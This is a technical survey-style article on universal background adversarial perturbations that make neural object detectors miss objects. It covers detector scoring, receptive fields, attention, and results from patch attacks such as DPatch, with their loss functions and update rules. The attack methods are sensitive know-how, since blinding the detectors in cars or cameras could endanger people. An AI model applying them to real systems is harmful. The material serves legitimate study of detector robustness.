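# Universal background perturbations that hide objects from deep object detectors

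## Object detectors and attacks that leave the object untouched

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and lists the objects in it, giving each a rectangle around it, a class name such as "person" or "car", and a score. Cars, security cameras, drones and farm machinery all use detectors. Researchers have known since the late 2010s that a carefully computed pattern can make a detector miss an object that any person would notice at once. The obvious place for such a pattern is on the object itself, for example on a person's T-shirt or a stop sign. A universal background perturbation is instead a single pattern that fills or alters the object's surroundings and leaves the object's own pixels unchanged. It is meant to make the detector miss the object in many images, including ones that were not used to compute the pattern.

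### From an image to a list of boxes

A street photograph might show a person, a car and a small dog (the scores below are invented to show the arithmetic). The detector's input is an array of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel. The network turns that array into many candidate boxes, most of which contain nothing of interest. In *You Only Look Once*, the paper that began the widely used YOLO family of detectors, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and had the network predict two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box had four numbers for its position and size and a fifth for confidence. Each cell also had 20 class probabilities, all conditional on an object being there.

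Later versions call the fifth number the objectness score: the detector's estimate that a candidate box contains any object, whatever its class. In the 2015 design it also took in how tightly the box fits. *YOLOv3* (2018), a frequent test subject in attack research, computes it by logistic regression, as a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two estimates gives the score of a box for a class:

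score = P(class | object) × objectness

Suppose the best box over the person has an objectness of 0.95 and a "person" probability of 0.96, for a score of 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.91. The car scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the dog, which is small and half in shadow, scores 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. The detector then discards every box below a confidence threshold that the operator sets. At a threshold of 0.25 it keeps all three objects, but at 0.5 it discards the dog's box even without an attack. To hide the dog at the lower threshold, an attacker only needs to reduce its objectness from 0.50 to 0.35, which lowers its score to 0.245.

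Detectors usually produce several candidate boxes for the same object. Suppose a second box over the person scores 0.70. Detectors judge whether two boxes are duplicates by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 tall and the second sits 20 pixels to the right, they share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, so the IoU is two thirds. The standard way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression, which Terven and Cordova-Esparza (2023) describe as a loop in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*. The program drops all boxes below the confidence threshold, keeps the highest-scoring one left, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats until it has kept or deleted every box. With a limit of 0.5, it deletes the duplicate box over the person.

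This loop makes the attack harder. If a pattern pushes only the 0.91 box below the threshold, the loop keeps the 0.70 box instead, and the person is still detected. To hide the person, the pattern has to push every box that fits them below the threshold.

Other detectors produce their list differently. Faster R-CNN works in two stages (Liu, Yang and colleagues, *DPatch*, 2018). One network rates nine boxes of set sizes and shapes at each position as "object" or "no object", and a second network classifies only the promising ones. YOLO26, a current model (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026), has no separate objectness score. One of its two output branches gives 8,400 candidates, each with four box values and a score per class, and still needs the clean-up loop. The default branch learns to give one box per object, returns at most 300 detections and skips the loop. An attack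 written to lower objectness has to target the class scores instead on such a model.

### Measuring how well a detector works

A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the box a human annotator drew reaches a set value, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose the detector also labels a litter bin in the street photograph "person", with a score of 0.30. At a score threshold of 0.25, three of four detections are correct and all three objects are found, so precision is 75% and recall is 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the bin and the dog, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 67%.

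Varying the threshold produces a precision-recall curve for each class. The area under the curve is that class's average precision, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP, for which higher is better. As Terven and Cordova-Esparza describe, the older PASCAL VOC benchmark has 20 classes and samples the curve at 11 points, while Microsoft's COCO has 80 classes, samples at 101 points, and averages over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Because of these differences, mAP figures from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Attack papers often report only mAP at an IoU requirement of 0.5.

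Even on a single dataset, mAP depends on the confidence threshold, because boxes that score below it are left out of the precision-recall curve. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) measured an unattacked YOLOv3 at 55.4% mAP with a threshold of 0.001 and 40.9% with a threshold of 0.5.

mAP is also a blunt instrument for the question of whether an object has been hidden. It falls when objects vanish, but also when boxes drift off their objects or false detections pile up. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems, list separate measures for these failures, among them the disappearance rate, the percentage of objects that the detector misses completely after the attack. For video, the natural measure is the detection rate, the share of frames in which the detector finds the target. Definitions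 of success need reading closely here. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for satellite and aerial images, counts an object as gone when no valid prediction of the same class remains. A dog that the detector now calls a cat would pass that test, though nobody would say that it was hidden.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, computed to make the output wrong. In the classic form, which Guo and colleagues write as $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, the attacker adds a small array $\delta$ to the image $x$ and keeps the norm of $\delta$ below a limit $\epsilon$. A common choice of norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 4/255 lets each value change by about 1.6% of its range, which is too little for a person to notice.

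A patch gives up on invisibility. It is a perturbation confined to one region, and unless someone states a limit, the pixels inside may take any value at all. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a paper on defending detectors, expresses this as a limit of $\epsilon = 1$, which on a 0-to-1 scale is no limit. What constrains the attacker is area. The same notation covers everything from a sticker to a full background:

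$$x^{adv} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $p$ is the attacker's pattern, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a patch, $m$ is 1 in a small rectangle. For a full background, $m$ is 1 everywhere except on the targets, the objects the attacker wants the detector to miss.

An attack can separately limit which pixels change and how much they change. Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, confined their perturbation to a few background patches and kept it faint by setting a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality that drops as distortion grows. Their patches are invisible to the eye, unlike most adversarial patches, which are garish.

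A perturbation is universal if one fixed pattern works on many images, including images that weren't used to make it. It does not necessarily work on other detectors. The attacker chooses the pattern that performs best on average over a large collection of images. *Segment and Complete* treats an attack tailored to one image and one location as strictly stronger. But a person holding a printed sheet cannot reprint it for every video frame, so an attack in front of a camera has to be universal to some degree.

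Transfer means success against a detector other than the one used to make the perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights and can compute which way to change each pixel to lower a score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but may query the detector and observe its outputs, or build the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. The same pattern can be white-box against the detector used to make it and black-box against another, which is the sense in which Liu and colleagues call DPatch a black-box attack.

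### Where the perturbation can lie

The location of the perturbation determines what a real-world attacker must buy, print or break into. Every example in the table is about hiding the dog.

| Location of the pattern | Example | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Faint noise over every pixel, the dog included | The image data between camera and detector |
| On the object | A patterned coat on the dog | The surface of every object to be hidden |
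| Beside the object | A board next to the dog | A surface that stays near the target |
| Distant corner | A poster at the edge of the view | Some surface in view, at sufficient size |
| Entire background | A screen or printed sheet behind the dog | Nearly everything that the camera records around the target |

The first physical attacks altered the objects themselves, which requires access to each one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image*, add that pasting patches on one by one works poorly on objects with complex shapes. Placing the pattern off the object avoids these problems. Lee and Kolter, for example, imagined a well-crafted sign on the pavement that blinds a self-driving car to pedestrians and other cars. But a sign fills only part of the frame, and Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, point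 out that a patch that covers more of the image must be either close to the camera or physically very big, and big patches are hard to print and carry. This difficulty is greatest for a full background. An attacker could plausibly lay printed sheets around a parked aircraft or put a bottle in front of a screen, but covering a busy street would be much harder.

*The Translucent Patch* proposes a sticker for the camera lens that hides every object of a chosen class. The attacker needs access to the camera but not to the scene. A targeted stop sign stays physically untouched, but its light may pass through the sticker, so its pixels can change. Such an attack falls outside the background category, which requires the target's own pixels to stay unchanged.

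A patch placed beside an object or in a corner of the image may reduce detections simply by covering something. DPatch sits in the top left corner by default, regardless of what is there. Li and colleagues kept their patches away from every object, at a distance of at least a fifth of the longest side of the largest object's box. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compare the number of objects detected with the trained patch against the number detected with a plain white patch of the same size in the same place. For full backgrounds, the equivalent control replaces the trained pattern with untrained random noise. Any replacement removes the original background, so without this control nobody can tell how much of the drop in detections comes from the training.

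### Hiding an object and inventing one

A hiding attack aims to make the detector miss the target. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "appearing attack" for the opposite, making the detector report an object that is not there. To invent a dog, the attacker needs only one candidate box to score above the threshold, and can often choose where. To hide a real dog by changing only the background, the attacker must suppress every box that would have counted as the dog, even though the dog's own pixels still provide evidence for it. An operator is also less likely to notice a hiding attack, because a missed pedestrian leaves no trace in the output, while a screen full of phantom pedestrians shows that something is wrong.

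Some attacks aim both to hide real objects and to create false detections. Li and colleagues minimise three quantities together: one to lower the scores of correct detections, one to shift their boxes out of place, and one to raise object scores over empty background so that false boxes outrank true ones. The targeted version of DPatch is meant to make the detector find only the patch. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models (2022)* tested patches under a drone, with the initial expectation that a patch would fill with false detections and suppress detections of nearby objects. On that reasoning, attaching the patch to the jeep one wants to hide makes no practical sense. Lee and Kolter argue, however, that a detector can recognise a DPatch-style patch with high confidence and still find everything around it.

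### A short chronology

The two oldest off-object attacks were posted in 2018 and appeared at their venues in 2019. Liu and colleagues posted DPatch, a 40 × 40 pixel square, in June, and Li and colleagues posted their faint background patches in September. In June 2019 Lee and Kolter printed a visible patch on ordinary printer paper and held it up in front of a webcam, instead of adding it to an image file.

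In 2022 Xu and colleagues put the attack in a background image rather than a patch. The drone study of overhead patches came out that June, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues published their analysis of patch size and placement in September. Work on aerial images continued in 2023.

*Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2027) presents the fullest version of the idea so far, with one trained pattern placed behind objects of many kinds. They released it as a preprint titled *Attack Anything* in August 2024 and revised it in August 2025. The journal version, in *Neural Networks*, is dated January 2027.

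## Why pixels outside an object affect its detection

A background attack can work only if the score of the dog's box depends on pixels outside the dog. In modern detectors it does, partly because of a design change that made them faster. R-CNN, an early neural detector, cut each candidate region out of the image and ran the network on each region separately, so nothing outside the cut-out could affect the result. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) note in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* that this was much slower and less accurate than what replaced it. YOLO and Faster R-CNN run their main network once over the whole image and compute every box from the shared result, so the network has already mixed information from the dog with information from the pavement when the detector scores the dog's box.

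### How a distant pixel reaches a box

Most of the mixing happens through convolution. A 3×3 convolutional layer computes each output value from a 3×3 window of its input and slides that window across the image. The stride is how far the window moves between outputs, so a stride of 2 makes the output half as wide and half as high as the input. Each value in a second layer depends on a window of the first layer's outputs, each of which depends on its own window of the image. An output's receptive field is the region of the input image that can influence it.

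*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on reconstructing medical images, gives the rule for calculating its width, working backwards from the output:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l \cdot r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$, $s_l$ is its stride, and $r_l$ is the width of the region that matters at that layer's output. Tracing a single value back through five 3×3 layers of stride 2 widens this region from 1 to 3, 7, 15, 31 and finally 63 pixels. Those five layers shrink a 416-pixel image to a grid of 13 × 13 cells, spaced 32 pixels apart. Each further 3×3 layer on this grid includes one more cell on either side, which adds 64 pixels to the width. Ten such layers add 640 pixels, for a total of 703, which is much wider than the image. A cell in the middle can therefore depend on every pixel, while one in a corner misses only a strip about 50 pixels wide along the two far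 edges.

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect the output more than pixels near its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's impact as the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. A central pixel has more paths through the layers to the output, so impact falls off from the centre in roughly a bell curve. If all filter weights are equal, the standard deviation of this curve after $n$ layers of stride 1 and filter width $k$ is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. The same calculation for the fifteen layers above gives about 84 pixels, so a pixel 168 pixels to the side of the centre has 14% of the central pixel's impact.

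The background still matters because there is a lot of it. In this equal-weights model, about 80% of the total influence on a cell comes from outside a 100 × 100 pixel box centred on it, and about 40% comes from outside a 200 × 200 box. Real networks learn unequal weights, so these figures are only illustrations. In a network for labelling street scenes with a theoretical field of 505 pixels, Luo and colleagues found that training widened the effective diameter from 100 pixels to about 150.

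Detection transformers add a second route, called attention. DETR, the first of them, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, or tokens, and lets each token collect information from all the others:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{z_{ts}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z_{ts'}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts} v_s$$

The number $z_{ts}$ measures how well token $s$ matches the query of token $t$, $v_s$ is the information at $s$, and $o_t$ is what $t$ receives. The weights $A_{ts}$ for each $t$ sum to 1, so raising one leaves less for the others. Suppose a token on the dog has a match of 5 with 20 other dog tokens and 0 with 1,000 background tokens. The 20 dog tokens then get 75% of the weight. If a pattern raises the match of one background token to 12, that token gets 98%, however far it is from the dog.

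Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, built patches that capture the attention of nearly all tokens at once, and cut DETR to below 3% mAP on COCO. Many newer models use deformable attention, in which each token reads from only a few learned positions. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, explain that this prevents a single hostile token from capturing all the others. They instead attacked the attention weights directly, with faint noise of at most 8/255 per value. DETR fell from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP, and DINO, which uses deformable attention, fell from 56.8 to 1.44. The result shows how heavily detection relies on these weights, but it does not test a background attack because the noise also covers the objects. A full background perturbation would cover most of the positions outside the target from which a deformable token might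 read, so the protection against a single hostile token probably matters less there.

### Adding up small contributions

A little calculus shows how weak influences can combine to hide an object. Let $s(x)$ be the logit of a box's objectness, that is, its value before the logistic function squeezes it between 0 and 1. If the attacker changes each input value $x_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

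$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{target}} g_i \delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum excludes the target's pixels, which the attacker does not change. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every other value against the sign of its gradient $g_i$, so that each term is negative.

The person in the street photograph had an objectness of 0.95, which is a logit of 2.94. Their box of 100 × 200 pixels contains 60,000 colour values, and a 416 × 416 image has 459,168 more outside it. If the background is mid-grey, each of those outside values can move by 0.5 in either direction. If their average gradient is also 0.00002 in size (an invented figure), moving them all in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by 459,168 × 0.00002 × 0.5 ≈ 4.6. The logit drops to about −1.65 and the objectness to 0.16, below even the lower threshold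 of 0.25. Changing the values inside the box would lower the logit by less, about 3.0, even if the average gradient there were five times as large.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.007. Consistent with this, Saha and colleagues found that the detector's mAP was 76.20 when a corner of the image was replaced with random noise, compared with 76.04 without it.

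A full background changes pixels by far more than the approximation assumes, but the formula becomes exact if $g_i$ is the gradient averaged along the straight line from the old image to the new one. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, use this form to estimate how a patch changes features inside a classifier. The gradient at the original image may approximate that average poorly, so attackers recompute the gradient after every step. Near-linearity also cannot fully explain why networks are vulnerable, because less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*.

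### Reliance on context without an attacker

Detectors react to an object's surroundings even without an adversarial pattern. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in another. Pasting an elephant into a living room made the detector miss a cup and some books, and label a chair as a couch. Across 29 images, 20.6% of positions substantially changed the detections of the original objects. Much of that came from the pasted object covering something, and the figure fell to 4.5% when the team kept only positions where it covered none of the original detections. For those same positions, the figure was 22.4% under a much stricter test that counted almost any shift in a box.

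They also traced one mistake, in which YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat "zebra", by changing the pixels around the cat and leaving the cat's own pixels unchanged. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not correct the label. Blacking out the pixels inside the box that were not cat corrected it to "cat". Then they put random values outside the box, and the label changed to "dog".

Image classifiers give a cleaner measurement, because each image has a single label. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and recombined their foregrounds and backgrounds. Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how much a wrong background lowers accuracy, they compared objects pasted onto another background from their own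 class with objects pasted onto one from a random class. Both versions contain the same pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy comes from the background's content. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds for models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for models trained on the nine classes.

They then searched for the backgrounds that misled the model most. For 87.5% of foregrounds, at least one background made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph did this to 52% of non-insect foregrounds. It was in effect a universal background, found by searching ordinary photographs instead of by training a pattern. But a classifier always outputs some label, so these backgrounds changed the object's label rather than making the object disappear.

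In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested whether changing the background makes five detectors, including YOLO26, miss objects. They took images with a single annotated object and replaced each background with a photograph of a place that contained no detectable objects. Missed objects increased by 90% for Deformable DETR, 159% for YOLO26 and 227% for Faster R-CNN. These increases are relative, so a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a 227% rise. False detections fell by 33% to 61%, so the detectors mostly reported nothing instead of reporting something else.

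Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only part of the loss, because some objects no longer have any candidate box in roughly the right place. On the 20% of backgrounds that matched their objects worst, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. This helps an attacker who has to remove every box that fits the object.

Pasting leaves edges and odd lighting, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted 36,335 objects in unedited COCO images by how often their class occurs in that kind of place. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth, though objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden, which could explain some of the extra misses. Surprisingly, detectors also missed 8% to 23% more objects in the most typical fifth than in the middle fifth. *How Far Is Too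 Far?* (2026) instead reports that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. The two studies may disagree because the first orders backgrounds by how often they occur with the object's class and the second by semantic distance.

An object's location can also affect whether it is detected. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports tests of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, on images with a synthetic robot inserted at random places on a road. The misses clustered in particular regions of the image. But moving the robot changes both its surroundings and its position in the frame, so the test does not show which caused the misses.

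### Closing the route

All of this shows that an object's surroundings affect its detection, but not that an adversarial pattern works through the receptive field. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that non-maximum suppression, the loop that deletes duplicate boxes, could also pass a change from one box to the next until it affects a distant object.

Saha and colleagues trained patches for the top left corner of the image that lowered the mAP of YOLOv2, an earlier version of YOLO, from 76.85 to 56.24 without touching the target objects. They then built a version of the detector with only 1×1 filters after layer 16. A 1×1 filter combines the features at one position and uses nothing from neighbouring positions, so the receptive field stops growing at that layer. This version scored 59.55 mAP on clean images and 59.57 on attacked ones, and none of the 20 object classes changed by more than 1.3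 points.

A cell's score depends only on the pixels in its receptive field. If the corner lies outside the receptive field of the dog's cell, the gradient there is zero, and no pattern in the corner can change the dog's score. The altered detector still had its clean-up loop, so the loop alone cannot explain why the patch worked on the original detector.

With the smaller receptive field, the detector lost 17 points on clean images and did barely better than the original under attack. Trains fell from 87.6 to 54.5 and sofas from 77.0 to 43.0, while people lost only 9 points. Saha and colleagues had warned that a fixed, small receptive field would hurt large objects, because a cell can no longer take in the whole object. The new filters also reduce the network's capacity, so the drop in accuracy is not due to lost context alone. The experiment also doesn't predict how a full background would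 affect the same detector, because a background begins at the target's outline and even a small receptive field extends past that.

### What a heat map can show

To see which parts of an image a detection depends on, Saha and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a standard method for explaining classifiers. Let $y$ be the confidence of one detection and $A^k_{ij}$ the value of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in a middle layer. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of each feature over all positions, and then multiplies the features by those averages:

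$$G_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The averaging discards the location. Suppose an image has two boats, and a "boat" feature has the value 2 at each. The score of the left boat's box has a gradient of 0.4 at the left boat and 0 at the right one. The average is 0.2, so Grad-CAM gives both boats a heat of 0.4, although the right boat has no effect on this box. The adapted version, DetGrad-CAM, multiplies before it adds:

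$$\tilde G_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Now the left boat gets 0.8 and the right boat gets 0. In one of the team's examples, Grad-CAM highlighted three boats when the target was a single boat.

DetGrad-CAM is useful for comparing detectors. Saha and colleagues used it to show that a detector they had trained to rely less on context was less influenced by areas outside the box. But DetGrad-CAM is a poor tool for finding a hiding attack. Such an attack adds regions that lower the score, and taking the maximum with zero removes every negative contribution, so the attack's pattern may not appear on the map. The map also shows positions in a middle layer, where each value has its own receptive field, so a bright spot inside the dog's box may contain information from the pavement. And because the method uses gradients at a single image, it cannot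 predict the effect of replacing the whole background.

### Imitation or swamping

There are two main accounts of what a trained pattern does once it can influence the target's score. It might imitate meaningful cues, for example by producing the features of a scene in which people rarely appear. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lists the relationships such a cue could disturb: between regions of the same object, between objects that occur together, between an object and its background, and between an object and the whole scene. Alternatively, the pattern might not resemble a meaningful scene, but add features strong enough to overwhelm those of the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that something close to this, which they called feature interference, explained most of their results.

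The accounts make different predictions, which experiments could check:

| Test | If the pattern imitates cues | If it swamps the object |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with photographs of the scene it supposedly imitates | Detections drop by a similar amount | Detections drop much less |
| Cut it into tiles and shuffle them | The effect weakens as the scene breaks up | The effect largely survives |
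| Try it on many object classes | It hides classes that do not belong in the scene | It hides most classes alike |
| Cap unusually large feature values | Little changes | The object reappears |

Zlotnikov and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs around an object also make detectors miss it, so unfamiliar surroundings alone have some effect. But some evidence favours imitation. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of universal perturbations aimed at a chosen class comes from meaningful local parts (semantic locality) and does not depend on exact position (spatial invariance). Both properties fit human perception, and perturbations made for a single image lack them.

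For small patches, the evidence favors swamping. When Saha and colleagues put an untrained out-of-context patch in the corner where their trained one had worked, mAP stayed at 75.93. *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which introduced universal patches against classifiers, describes them as so salient to the network that it ignores the other items in the scene. Inside ResNet-50, a common classifier, Yu and colleagues compared the largest change a patch made to any feature vector with the average length of the vectors in the clean image. The ratio rose from 1.05 in an early layer to 3.39 in the last one. ResNet-50 averages its final features over the whole image, so one very large vector can dominate the output. A detector scores each box from its own cell, so large features elsewhere must still reach that cell to affect the score.

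Zhang and colleagues measured whether an image or a perturbation added to it has more influence on a classifier's output. They ran the classifier on each alone and on the two added together, then correlated the outputs. With a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the combined output closely followed the perturbation's and had almost no correlation with the image's. With random noise instead, the combined output followed the image's, with a correlation of 0.91 for moderate noise. They concluded that universal perturbations contain features of their own, and that images act like noise added to them. This makes the accounts harder to separate, because the perturbation dominates by being strong, but it also contains the features of a recognisable class.

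Full backgrounds may not behave like patches. Yu and colleagues argue that the very large features arise only because a patch is small and has to concentrate its effect. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence for classifiers, similarly relies on the idea that a patch that can reach only a few features has to make them abnormally large. A background that surrounds the target can instead change thousands of features moderately. It could then hide the object without making any single value unusually large, and in that case capping large values would not restore the detection. Zhang and colleagues' comparison would still work. Its three inputs would be the target on plain grey, the background alone and the two together, and it would use the features at the target's cell instead of the classifier's output.

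## Small patches placed away from the object

The earliest off-object attacks changed only a few background patches or one corner of the image, but detectors still lost much of their accuracy. Not all of these results show that objects were hidden, because some attacks also aimed to produce false detections, which lower mAP too.

### Faint patches fitted to each image

Li and colleagues attacked what they call the single shot module, which is the whole detector in a one-stage design such as YOLO and the first-stage network in Faster R-CNN. If that first-stage network proposes no box around an object, the second stage cannot classify it.

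The attack changes the patches to lower the sum of three losses. The correct-class loss covers every box $j$ in the set $T$ of boxes that fit a real object (an IoU above 0.5 and a score above 0.1 for the right class):

$$L_{class} = -\sum_{j \in T} \log s_j^{\hat c}$$

Here $s_j^{\hat c}$ is the score of the strongest wrong class. A box's class scores sum to 1, so raising this score lowers the score of the right class. Faster R-CNN's proposal network has only two classes, "object" and "background", so the strongest wrong class for a real object is always "background", and the loss pushes the detector to miss the object. In a one-stage detector, the strongest wrong class may be another kind of object, so the detector may relabel a person as a dog and still report a box.

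The box-shape loss is $\exp(-\sum_{j \in T} d_j^2)$, where $d_j$ measures how far the predicted position and size are from the correct ones. The loss shrinks as these errors grow. The false-detection loss has the same form as the correct-class loss, but it applies to boxes that overlap a patch but no real object, and it raises the score of their highest-scoring object class.

The program also chooses where the patches go. It groups objects that are close together, since one patch can lie within the receptive fields of several of them, and gives each group three patches. Each patch starts at a fifth of an object's size. The program slides candidates of five shapes across the image and keeps those where the gradient of the loss is strongest, if they do not overlap or come too close to an object. At every step, the patches grow slightly in the direction that adds the most gradient.

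The attack stops after 250 steps, or earlier if no correct box is left or the distortion reaches its limit. That limit is a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels for two-stage detectors and 30 for one-stage detectors. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, pixel values typically change by about 4.5 and 8 at these limits.

Li and colleagues tested 13 detectors on 2,000 COCO images. On average, mAP fell by about 42% of its original value. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for five of the detectors, with the base network in brackets. SSD is another one-stage detector.

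| Detector | No attack | Random noise | Correct-class loss only | False-detection loss only | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | 62.4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| SSD (VGG-16) | 48.3 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| YOLOv2 (MobileNet) | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 32.7 | 33.3 |

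Random noise of the same strength in the patches did almost nothing, so the damage comes from the training. For Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101, the correct-class loss alone accounts for 26 of the 30 points lost, which is good evidence that the attack suppressed real objects. For YOLOv2, however, the false-detection loss alone removed 23 of 24 points, so the detector may still have found most of the objects. The program computes new patches for every image, so these results don't show that a universal pattern would work.

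### How false detections lower mAP

mAP can be misleading. Suppose a set of images contains four people, and the detector finds them all with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and no false detections. Average precision for "person" is 100%. A pattern then adds four false "person" boxes, each with a score of 0.95. These rank above the real people, so precision is 1/5 when the detector reaches the first real person and 4/8 when it reaches the last. Average precision uses the best precision at each level of recall or beyond it, which is 50% throughout, so it falls to 50% even though the detector still finds all four people.

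If the pattern instead hides two of the four people and adds no false boxes, precision stays at 100% but recall reaches only 50%. Average precision is again about 50%, even though the detector still detects all four people in the first case.

A false box lowers the score only for the class in its label. Four false "television" boxes, for example, would leave the score for "person" at 100%. This helps in interpreting the results of DPatch.

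### DPatch and the problem of impossible pixels

To train a targeted DPatch, Liu and colleagues replace an image's true labels with a single false one, a box at the patch's position with a class the attacker chooses. They then change the patch to lower the detector's ordinary training loss on that label.

On PASCAL VOC, a 20 × 20 patch with the class "tv" cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1 to about 1. The class mattered a lot, since a "bike" patch left mAP at about 25 and a "boat" patch at 33.5. Location hardly mattered, as the "bike" patch left mAP at 25.1 in a fixed position and 25.5 in random ones. The detectors' object proposals gathered on the patch.

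With the "tv" patch, average precision fell from 84.5 to 0.16 for horses and from 76.6 to 0 for trains. False "tv" boxes don't count against either class, so the detector must have missed, mislabelled or misplaced nearly all the horses and trains. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022), a later paper on patch attacks, attributes the success of such attacks to a conspicuous patch that produces false positives, but that cannot be the whole explanation for these results.

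A more serious objection comes from Lee and Kolter, who point out that the DPatch method never keeps pixel values within the valid range. The training can therefore make a pixel many times brighter than white, which no ordinary image file can store and no printer can print. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with and without clipping, the step that forces each value back between 0 and 1. They also tried a simpler objective, which keeps the true labels $y$ and raises the detector's loss $J$ on them:

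$$p \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_p J(x^{adv}, y))\big)$$

| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP at threshold 0.001 | mAP at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch method, no clipping | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Loss on true labels, no clipping | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| DPatch method, clipped | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Loss on true labels, clipped | 13.8 | 7.2 |

Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch struggles because the patch's false label belongs to a single grid cell. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is low, and reporting everything else as well raises it only slightly. If the loss is computed with the true labels instead, every cell that a real object overlaps adds to it, and missing the object raises it most.

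The clipped patches were 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image and appeared at random positions, so they sometimes covered objects. Lee and Kolter note that the clipped DPatch did only slightly better than a random image. Covering objects may therefore explain most of the 16-point drop DPatch caused, but it less easily explains the further 26 points that Lee and Kolter's own patch removed.

Their mAP figures don't separate missed objects from false detections, because the scoring includes any boxes on the patch. The webcam test is more direct evidence of missed objects. With the printed patch in view, YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects that the patch did not touch, even moving ones. The effect weakened with distance, so a patch at the side of the frame had to be larger to disable distant detections, and it failed on objects detected with high confidence.

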